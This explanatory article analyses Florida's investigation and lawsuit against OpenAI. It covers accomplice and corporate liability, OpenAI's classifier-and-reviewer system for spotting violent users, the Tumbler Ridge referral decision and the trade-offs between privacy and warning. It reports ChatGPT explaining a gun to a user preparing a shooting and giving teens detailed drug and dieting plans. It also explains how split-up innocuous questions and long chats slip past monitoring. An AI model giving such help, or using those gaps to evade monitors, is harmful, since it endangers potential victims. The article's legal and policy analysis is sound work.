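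Proving that ChatGPT's answers assisted Phoenix Ikner would be the easier part, because the instruction does not require proof that he would have failed without them. ChatGPT's explanation of the Glock is the answer most likely to count as assistance, because Florida alleges that he killed both men with that gun. OpenAI's reply that the information was public would not rule this out. If a man reads a gun manual aloud to a friend who he knows is about to commit murder, he has helped, even though anyone can download the manual.

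Intent is much harder to prove. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that an accomplice generally has to act with the purpose of making the crime succeed, not just know about it. The guide relies mostly on federal cases, which do not bind Florida's courts on Florida law, but Florida's "conscious intent" test is similarly demanding.

*Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) illustrates the difference with a 1967 California case. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He tolerated them as long as they paid, but did not charge them more or give them special treatment. The court held that his knowing assistance was not a crime, because he had no stake in the prostitution and no intent to further it. Laura Sheppard, a defence lawyer who has represented a mass shooter, expects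 OpenAI's developers to have a similar defence. But murder is far more serious than prostitution, and jurors would be much quicker to infer a bad purpose if someone had knowingly helped a killer.

### Whose state of mind counts as the company's?

The basic federal rule comes from a 1909 Supreme Court case about the New York Central railway, one of whose managers had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. The court rejected the company's argument that it could not be criminally liable for what an individual employee did. Under the rule, a company can be guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's intent then counts as the company's.

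Prosecutors have used corporate liability against some large firms. The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, lists cases against Purdue Pharma over opioids, Volkswagen over emissions tests, Pfizer over the marketing of a drug and Exxon over an oil spill. In each case, people at the company made the choices that led to the charges. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that the Florida case was unusual and tricky because "it was a product that encouraged this crime".

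OpenAI's employees trained ChatGPT, set its rules and decided to release it, but none of them wrote its answers to Ikner. No evidence has emerged that any employee read the conversation before the shooting. Unless someone did, it is hard to see how anyone at the company could have intended for him to kill people at the student union.

A prosecutor might try to get round this by treating ChatGPT as an employee. Just Security expects such arguments to become more common as companies let AI act for them. It cites a 2024 precedent from British Columbia, where a tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity.

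But that was a civil claim for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require an intent to deceive. Treating ChatGPT as an employee would attribute its answers to OpenAI, but it would not establish an intent to kill. Sheppard argues that software cannot want anything, so it cannot have the guilty mind the law requires. Even if software can want things, prosecutors would still have to prove that ChatGPT wanted Ikner to commit murder, and the published logs contain no evidence that it did.

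### Two shop assistants and a chatbot

Suppose a man asks a gun shop clerk how to take the safety off a shotgun. The clerk suspects nothing and explains, and an hour later the man kills someone. The explanation helped him, but the clerk did not intend to help with a murder and is not guilty of one. Since no other employee intended it either, the shop is not guilty.

Now suppose that the man first says he is going to shoot people at the student union at lunchtime, and the assistant explains the safety anyway. The explanation is the same, but a murder charge is now realistic. The assistant could argue, as Lauria might have, that he did not care what happened and only wanted to sell a gun. A jury would not have to believe him, and could conclude from his decision to help that he meant the plan to succeed. Under the 1909 rule, the shop could be guilty too, even if its owner was at home and knew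 nothing, because answering customers is part of the assistant's job and he was trying to make a sale for his employer.

In the last version, the man types the question into a chatbot, which answers him. The company's managers have been warned in general terms that people sometimes ask the chatbot about violence and that it sometimes helps them. They know that one of their many users might do something terrible, but they do not know about this man, his target or his plans for lunchtime, and would presumably be horrified to find out. The chatbot has assisted him, but nobody at the company has the conscious intent that the jury instruction requires, so a murder charge should fail.

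The result would be the same if the man had typed out his entire plan, unless an employee read it. So a company would be safer from a murder charge if a customer told its chatbot his plan than if he told a shop assistant. That seems perverse, which helps explain why Uthmeier's comparison is so appealing.

Ikner's case falls somewhere between those of the two assistants. In the published messages, he did not tell ChatGPT that he was going to shoot anyone, but a person who had received all his questions that morning would have had good reason to suspect it. Sheppard goes further, writing that Ikner "had made his intentions clear" and that his adviser, if human, would be an accomplice. That conclusion is too hasty, because someone can suspect a murder without wanting it to happen. Uthmeier may be right that prosecutors would charge such a person, since a charge needs much less evidence than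 a conviction. To convict, they would probably need more, such as messages in which the person urged Ikner on.

Even if Uthmeier is right about the imaginary person, we can conclude little about OpenAI from that. Jurors can draw conclusions about a person's mind, but the case against the company lacks a guilty mind.

Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, compares OpenAI to a carmaker instead. She said in Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) that she would not blame a manufacturer for a driver who committed manslaughter. This comparison better reflects what OpenAI's staff knew and wanted, but it describes the product less accurately, because a car does not give the driver new advice at each stage of a plan.

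Just Security suggests a more useful comparison, between two American companies whose customers were breaking the law. At Backpage, a classified advertising website, staff edited prostitution ads to disguise what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two company officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. The government also charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove intent.

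The guide draws three tests from these cases: how closely the company tailored its help to the crime, whether the help mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. ChatGPT tailored its answers to Ikner's questions far more closely than FedEx tailored its deliveries, which counts against OpenAI, although software, not staff, did the tailoring. The other two tests favour OpenAI. According to Michigan Public, its spokesperson said that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day "for legitimate purposes", and nobody has suggested that OpenAI tried to attract murderers. The case against FedEx collapsed although the company had allegedly received warnings about particular customers.

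### Could OpenAI be guilty of recklessness or negligence?

Prosecutors could avoid the problem of intent by charging a lesser crime. The experts AFP consulted thought recklessness or negligence were the most plausible charges. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and choosing to ignore it. Criminal negligence is carelessness much worse than the kind that would lose a civil case. AFP notes that such charges are often misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime. In Florida, however, causing a death through "culpable negligence" is manslaughter, which is a felony.

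To convict OpenAI of manslaughter, the state would have to prove that the company's recklessness or negligence caused the deaths, whereas an accomplice only has to have helped. Sheppard expects developers to contest causation. They would have a good argument, because Ikner already had access to guns and jurors might well doubt that safer answers would have saved anyone.

Earlier cases show how hard it is to hold a company criminally liable. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors said executives had known about the dangerous design and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. In Arizona, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a show.

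Just Security contrasts these with the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about thirty times before, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court later explained that this kind of murder requires a person to know that they are endangering someone's life. Knoller knew that her dogs were dangerous, whereas OpenAI's managers may have known only that a product with a vast number of users would sometimes help a dangerous person.

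The evidence that Florida needs depends on what it accuses OpenAI of:

- If the accusation is reckless design, prosecutors need something like test results from before the shooting, showing that ChatGPT would help a user who had hinted at an attack. They would also want to show that a workable fix existed and that a manager who understood the danger decided to go without it.
- If it is ignoring warnings, they need reports of similar incidents or complaints from staff, and proof that these reached someone with the power to act. It would help if the warnings were about attacks on people and not misuse in general.
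- If it is wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts, they need evidence of a choice not to know. An instruction to stop looking at dangerous conversations would be an example. A monitoring system that simply missed Ikner would not.

Tokson told AFP that a conviction without internal documents was possible in theory but difficult in practice. The lawyer Michelle Ramsden (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers*, cites a recent civil case in New Mexico as a model for what prosecutors may be looking for. The jury there found Meta liable after seeing evidence that the company knew about specific harms to children, received repeated warnings and kept the designs that caused the harm.

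Proving that OpenAI knew its chatbot was too agreeable would not be enough, because prosecutors would still have to connect that knowledge with a serious risk of killings. John Banzhaf, a law professor, told The College Fix that most AI programs are designed to support whatever the user proposes, "even if that is suicide, murder, or some other crime". He overstates this tendency, since ChatGPT did sometimes direct Ikner towards help.

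Only warnings OpenAI received before 17 April 2025 can show that it was reckless about the Florida State shooting. Uthmeier has since added a second case, the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students in April 2026. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. OpenAI knew about Ikner by then, so prosecutors could argue that it had received a specific warning. They would still have to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the killings, and advice on hiding a body afterwards would not have done so.

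### What lawyers make of the case

Most of the lawyers who have commented think Florida will struggle. *When AI advice enters a murder case* (Man, 2026) reports that legal scholars expect a criminal case to be "a much steeper uphill battle" than the earlier civil ones, mainly because of intent. Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution agrees that the case will be difficult for Uthmeier. He also worries that a successful prosecution would encourage AI tools to monitor people and guess whether they are planning crimes, and he asks how far people want this to go.

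Mary Anne Franks of George Washington University views the investigation more favorably. She called it "an incredibly important case" whatever the outcome, because it draws attention to the dangers of AI systems. Brandon Garrett of Duke University thinks regulation would be "a much more sensible system" than prosecution, and says Congress and the Trump administration have failed to provide it.

Sheppard accepts that current law does not cover chatbots but doubts that regulation is enough. She suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind, when a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still produces answers that clearly help. She admits that her proposal leaves open whom to punish and how. The proposal also raises the question of what "full knowledge" means for software. If it means only that the incriminating words were somewhere in the conversation,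 a company could be guilty because of messages that no human had read.

### Uthmeier's proposal for a new crime

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products take part in crimes, whether they own, control or only supply the product, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The main targets would be firms with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims and a court-appointed monitor. A court might also suspend a company's business in Florida, though only after a conviction, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). The law might extend to social media companies that use AI.

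The Capitolist reported that Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. The law's effect would depend almost entirely on that. If prosecutors still had to prove that someone at the company wanted the crime to happen, the law would mostly add new punishments for an offence they could hardly ever prove. If they had to show that managers consciously ignored a serious risk, the charge would resemble the recklessness charges they can already consider, though the law might define the company's duties more clearly.

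If prosecutors did not have to prove any state of mind, a company could be guilty whenever its chatbot's answers helped a criminal, even if the question looked innocent and the company had taken every reasonable precaution. The law would treat it more harshly than the gun shop whose assistant suspected nothing. Because the proposal covers distributors, a business that only offers its customers another company's chatbot could also be liable. A narrower law could limit liability to cases where the user had made a violent plan obvious and the company had no reasonable system for noticing. That would deal with the perverse result of the typed confession without making companies liable for every misuse.

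Uthmeier does not concede that present law has a gap. "A chatbot cannot be charged," he said, but he insisted that the corporation behind it can. He could reasonably want a new law just to add penalties or remove doubt. Still, the proposal would be less urgent if he were confident that section 777.011 already covered a company in OpenAI's position. The new law would also come too late for the Florida State case, because the US Constitution bars a state from punishing someone under a criminal law passed after the event.

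For that criminal case, Uthmeier needs evidence about people, and by September he seemed to be looking for it. According to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026), he asked how aware executives were of ChatGPT's behaviour and "What intentionality was there?" Those are better questions for a criminal case than what would have happened to ChatGPT if it were a person. He also told reporters to expect more subpoenas within about a week.

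Perry reported that nobody had drafted the legislation when Uthmeier announced the proposal, although Uthmeier said he had spoken with several interested lawmakers. *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026) explains that the Legislature cannot consider it before the next regular session begins in March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

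## What does OpenAI do when a user seems to be planning violence?

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to help with violence and runs software that looks for signs of violence in users' conversations. Trained reviewers read what the software flags and can ban the user. In a few cases, the company tells the police. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told the police more than 200 times between July and September 2026. In Phoenix Ikner's case, OpenAI went to the police only after the shooting.

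### From a message to the police

OpenAI describes the process most fully in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which it published on 28 April, a week after Florida opened its criminal investigation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could "meaningfully enable violence". It still wants ChatGPT to answer neutral questions about violence, which people ask for historical, educational or preventive reasons, but to leave out operational detail. Most of Ikner's questions on the morning of the shooting could pass for neutral if read one at a time.

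Other software monitors the conversations, including classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category such as threats of violence. Someone has to set the score at which the software flags a conversation. A lower threshold catches more dangerous people but also sends reviewers more harmless chats. OpenAI admitted in an August 2025 blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked.

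Reviewers look at a flagged message along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. OpenAI tells the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It does not tell them about most users it bans for violence, but the ban alerts those users that OpenAI has noticed something.

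Reviewers may still catch a bad answer from ChatGPT, but they are unlikely to see a conversation that the software misses. They may also be too slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. Even if reviewers had quickly read Ikner's questions on the morning of the attack, the police would have had little time to respond.

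### What was in place in April 2025?

OpenAI was already training its models to refuse when the Florida State shooting happened in April 2025. It had first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024. It is less clear how the later stages worked then. By June 2025, OpenAI's software was flagging accounts for violence and its reviewers were considering whether to call the police. Some version of that system probably existed in April, but OpenAI did not explain it to the public until the August post.

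Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reprints a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If that was still true in April 2025, they were not looking for the sort of despair that Ikner had been expressing for a year. The list of problems they did look for does not include planned attacks, but it gives only examples, so they may have looked for those too.

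OpenAI does not appear to have reported that it flagged, reviewed or banned Ikner's account before the shooting. Florida's prosecutors will want to know whether the software failed to flag him, a flag sat in a queue, or a reviewer read the messages and dismissed them.

OpenAI has changed several of its rules since:

- Between June 2025 and February 2026, it made its criteria for police referral more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack.
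- In May 2026, it announced a way for ChatGPT to carry warning signs from one conversation into another.
- Since July 2026, it has alerted parents who link their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence.
- On 30 October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. OpenAI said the changes would start within weeks.

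The more flexible referral criteria fix a different problem from the one in Ikner's published messages. In those messages, he wrote about place, timing and weapons but did not say he intended to shoot anyone.

The October limits might have removed the 2014 library shooting that ChatGPT gave him as an example, but it is unclear whether they would have stopped it from predicting the coverage of a future attack. A less prominent change might have helped more. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused. That could have affected its answers about the guns if the software had identified the earlier questions as warning signs.

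### Why are ordinary questions harder to catch than a threat?

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in the car park of a sports centre and shooting her if she rejected him. 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the local police, who arrested him. A classifier could have flagged him from any one of several messages.

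Ordinary questions can be much stronger evidence together than individually. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one user in a million is planning a shooting, and that planners are 20 times as likely as other people to ask each of three questions: how the news would cover a shooting, when a building is busiest, and how to take the safety off a gun. Asking one of these questions raises the chance that the user is a planner to about 1 in 50,000, which is far too low to justify calling the police. Asking all three raises it to about 1 in 125.

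Software that scores each message separately would never arrive at 1 in 125, but multiplying the three numbers would often give the wrong answer because the questions are not independent. A crime novelist might ask all of them in an afternoon. The order and timing of the questions can help separate the novelist from someone planning violence, but teaching a classifier to use them is much harder than teaching it a list of threatening phrases.

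OpenAI admitted in its August 2025 post that parts of a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules.

If the user starts a new chat for each question, ChatGPT also needs a record of the earlier ones. Its ordinary memory feature is meant to personalize answers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a different feature, called safety summaries. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern comes up. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. A note on something like Ikner's question about Timothy McVeigh, which he asked nearly a year before the shooting, might therefore have expired, but notes on his questions from the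 morning of the shooting should not have.

OpenAI tested these changes on conversations that simulated dangerous situations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm but by only 16% in cases where the user might harm someone else. When the test spanned several conversations, safe responses in cases of harm to others improved by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

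OpenAI did not publish the success rates behind these percentages, so we can't tell from them how often ChatGPT still fails. If ChatGPT had responded safely in half of the single-conversation tests about harming others, a 16% improvement would raise that to 58%, or to 66% if OpenAI means percentage points. In either case, it would still fail more than a third of those tests. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, but these results come from OpenAI's own testing.

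Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported in October, however, that an outside group had tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found failures in five key areas. The group, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, called the product an unacceptable risk. It was judging the teenage version as a whole, and Ikner, at 20, was no longer a teenager.

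The notes can also be wrong. In OpenAI's evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note wrongly records that someone talked about hurting people, ChatGPT could treat them as a possible threat in later chats, without their knowing why.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, The Standard reported. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to Van Rootselaar. This case is worse for the company than Ikner's in one respect, because people at OpenAI had read Van Rootselaar's messages.

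OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 and sent it to reviewers. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that some wanted to call the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm critical of OpenAI, but the company does not dispute that it considered a referral, and says the messages did not meet its threshold at the time. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

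After a meeting with Canadian ministers, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026) said that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the account, but that OpenAI had since changed its criteria and would refer the same account to the police "if it were discovered today".

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working on the new criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have checked whether any of the accounts it had already banned for violence met the new standard. O'Leary does not mention such a review. It would have been much less work than searching everyone's chats again, and it might have led OpenAI to give Van Rootselaar's name to the police before the attack.

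O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but the company found this account only after the police released the attacker's name. OpenAI promised better detection of returning users, a direct contact for the Canadian police and regular checks of its software's thresholds.

The second account shows how little a ban can achieve alone. A ban stops ChatGPT from helping through one account, but the user can still open another, use a different chatbot or keep planning without one. OpenAI may also lose its best way to see what the person is planning.

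Altman apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in late April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* notes that OpenAI published a description of its safeguards a few days later that did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

Despite the outcome, the employees who opposed a referral may have been reasonable, since they did not know what would happen and may have seen many similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. But some of their colleagues read the same messages and wanted to call the police, and OpenAI now accepts that such an account should be referred.

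### How many innocent users would a good detector flag?

Even a very accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people, because so few users are planning an attack. Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning an attack in a given month. The detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. Reviewers then read every flagged case and judge 99% of them correctly. These numbers are made up, and real accuracy would probably be lower.

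| | Planning an attack | Not planning one |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 499,999,500 |
| Users the software flags | 495 | about 500,000 |
| Users the reviewers still suspect | about 490 | about 5,000 |

The software would flag about a thousand innocent people for every person planning violence. If each case took ten minutes to review, OpenAI would need more than 500 full-time reviewers. After that review, about ten innocent people would still be flagged for every person planning violence, and reporting everyone who remained would send the police to 5,000 innocent people a month.

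OpenAI actually made just over 200 referrals in three months, or about two a day. It must be using much stricter criteria, or software that flags far fewer people, and either risks missing some people who are planning violence. OpenAI has not said how many of the referrals led to an arrest or were mistakes, or which countries they concerned. Rijo points out that it also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether 200 is a lot.

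The company reports far more people for child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026. The law requires companies to report such material. Software can often recognise a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a database, but OpenAI can't use a database to determine whether a man who writes that he wants to kill someone means it.

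OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. It has not committed to publishing the number of false alarms, the figure that would help most in judging the system.

### Privacy or a warning?

Al-Sibai wrote that many users were angry when OpenAI revealed in August 2025 that it scanned chats and might report people to the police. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend, and some of those who describe violent thoughts are trying to understand or get rid of them. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop talking, and then ChatGPT cannot steer them towards help. OpenAI accepts this argument when users are suicidal. In the August post, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

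A referral also bypasses a legal check on the police. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), officers normally need valid legal process to read someone's chats, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to only one. When OpenAI refers a user to the police, its own staff decide whether the danger is serious enough, and the user has no chance to object.

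A referral from OpenAI can lead to the user's arrest. In Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer spent nearly two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking other people. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and the police arrested him on 19 June 2026. Investigators believed he planned to kill the boy by 20 June. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, quotes a police chief as saying that everything OpenAI had reported proved true. The farmer's lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot.

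The farmer spent 54 days in custody. When the BBC's report came out in September, he was wearing an electronic tag and the police had not charged him. His lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports. The objection is fair, because the replies could show whether he was answering a leading question or playing along with a story. But if the police were right about the date, waiting for better evidence could have led to a child's death.

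The financial analyst in Florida pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he did not own the guns he had boasted about, so it is hard to know how close he was to acting. Anthropic also makes such reports. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude, its chatbot, about violent ideas.

The usual model for a duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens, even though this means breaking confidentiality.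 The victims' lawsuits will test whether a chatbot company has a similar legal duty.

A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge danger and can ask another question, while OpenAI has text from hundreds of millions of strangers, which software reads first. This is a good reason not to make the company liable for every threat in its records, because under that rule it would protect itself by reporting thousands of harmless people. Eugene Volokh's worry about AI tools that guess who is planning a crime also applies here.

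The comparison with a therapist is much stronger once trained people have read the messages and think that someone is in danger. By then, the user has already lost most of the privacy at stake. OpenAI's users also have less privacy than they may think. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) found from leaked documents that people also read some chats to improve the company's models. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. That is true, but it is a reason to follow a careful procedure, perhaps calling a parent or a mental health team when there is time, rather than to do nothing beyond closing the account.

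## What does Florida's lawsuit claim, and how does it use the profile?

Florida's lawsuit is mainly about how OpenAI designed, tested and advertised ChatGPT. Only a few paragraphs of the 83-page complaint cover the Florida State shooting. James Uthmeier's office filed the suit on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman. No earlier government action against the company had named Altman personally, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

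The state accuses OpenAI of telling families that ChatGPT was safe while knowing it was not. The first paragraph of the complaint, responding to OpenAI's web page for parents, reads "Not so." The complaint also blames ChatGPT for killings, suicides, addiction among teenagers, bad medical and tax advice, and a decline in users' ability to think. Attorney General Uthmeier told reporters that he wanted the company to pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026).

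The evidence behind these accusations is uneven, and only some of it concerns ChatGPT directly. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and got detailed plans from ChatGPT for drug use and extreme dieting, usually after a brief warning. Other evidence is about chatbots in general. The state describes a test in which a chatbot encouraged a user posing as a teenage girl who was hearing voices to take a trip into the woods, but it does not say the chatbot was ChatGPT. Several of the people whose stories the state tells also lived outside Florida, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. Their stories may help show what OpenAI knew about its product, but Florida will still need evidence of harm to Floridians.

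### The ten counts

Four of the ten counts rest on FDUTPA, the state's main consumer protection law.

The simplest claim is deception. Florida has to show that OpenAI said or omitted something that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to that consumer's detriment. It does not have to show that anyone meant to deceive. The state's examples include a post headed "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre family farm, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI could answer that the GPT-5 description is ordinary sales talk, and that ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. The promise about teenagers is harder to defend, because it is specific and a parent might rely on it. Florida also claims that ChatGPT's use of the word "I" is deceptive. That argument is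 weak for most adults, who know that they are using a chatbot, but it may be stronger for young children.

A practice can also violate FDUTPA by being unfair. Florida argues that ChatGPT causes substantial injuries that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. That would be very hard to prove about ChatGPT as a whole, since a court would have to weigh the harm against everything millions of Floridians use it for. Florida has a better chance with a particular practice, such as offering a free version that the state alleges has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". OpenAI told Law360 that it has a tool that predicts users' ages and a default setting for people whose age it can't detect. Predicting age is not the same as verifying it, but it is still some safeguard.

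The third FDUTPA count, unconscionability, fits the facts poorly. By the state's own account, it requires both that the consumer had no meaningful choice and that the contract terms unreasonably favoured the company. Florida points out that OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, as nearly every website does. The state's real objection is about safety, not the contract's terms. The fourth count, on children's data, could produce the largest penalties.

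Two counts allege negligence. For ordinary negligence, Florida must prove that the defendants owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused harm as a result. Gross negligence requires a conscious disregard for an exceptional danger, and could lead to punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. The state says that "the State of Florida and its citizens" suffered damage, but it does not put a figure on its losses or list costs such as treatment or policing. It will have to do so for a jury to award compensation.

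Another two counts rely on strict product liability, which makes a company liable for a dangerous defect even if it was careful. For the first, Florida can prove that ChatGPT's design is defective by showing that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits. The complaint says that a safer design was feasible, but describes it only as ChatGPT without "the harm-causing features". A convincing case would need an engineer to show that a specific change would have prevented specific answers without ruining the chatbot. In the second count, Florida says that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. Both counts would fail if ChatGPT is not legally a product, which OpenAI argues in the shooting victims' cases, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

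Fraudulent misrepresentation is the only count that leaves Altman out, as ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* also notes. Fraud normally requires that somebody relied on a statement the speaker knew was false. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" describes carelessness, which would not be enough for fraud. The state also says that consumers relied on OpenAI's promises, but it doesn't name one who did, although courts expect fraud claims to be specific.

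The last count is public nuisance, which means unreasonable harm to a right the public shares, such as by polluting a river or blocking a road. This count is useful to a state because the court can order the defendant to end the nuisance, and the case doesn't depend on any one victim. But most of the injuries in the complaint happened to individuals in private conversations, and many private injuries don't automatically amount to the loss of a public right. The shooting is closer to a traditional public nuisance, because the people on the lawn at Florida State were in danger whether or not they used ChatGPT.

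### Children's data and the size of the penalties

The fourth FDUTPA count relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires an online service to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The law applies to services aimed at children and to any other service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's information. Florida alleges that OpenAI collects data as soon as someone starts typing, even without an account, and that children can register by giving a false date of birth.

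The main dispute is likely to be over actual knowledge. Florida argues that OpenAI must know that children use ChatGPT, because the press has reported it so widely. OpenAI could reply that knowing some of its users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. A saved conversation in which a girl tells ChatGPT that she is ten would be much better evidence than a newspaper survey.

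A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of FDUTPA. Wilful violations include those where the defendant should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has "tens of thousands" of users under 13 in the state, but gives no source for the number. If there are 20,000 and the court treats each child as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. That is about 0.02% of OpenAI's market value, which Florida puts at $850 billion.

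How to count violations is open to dispute, and the choice makes an enormous difference. The table is based on the same 20,000 children and an assumed 50 conversations each.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of unlawful practice, if there are five | 5 | $50,000 |
| Each child | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each conversation with a child | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |

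These are upper limits, and a judge could order far less. The number of children counted could also be smaller. If OpenAI had actual knowledge of only 500 of them, because they had told ChatGPT their age, the limit would be $5 million at one violation per child.

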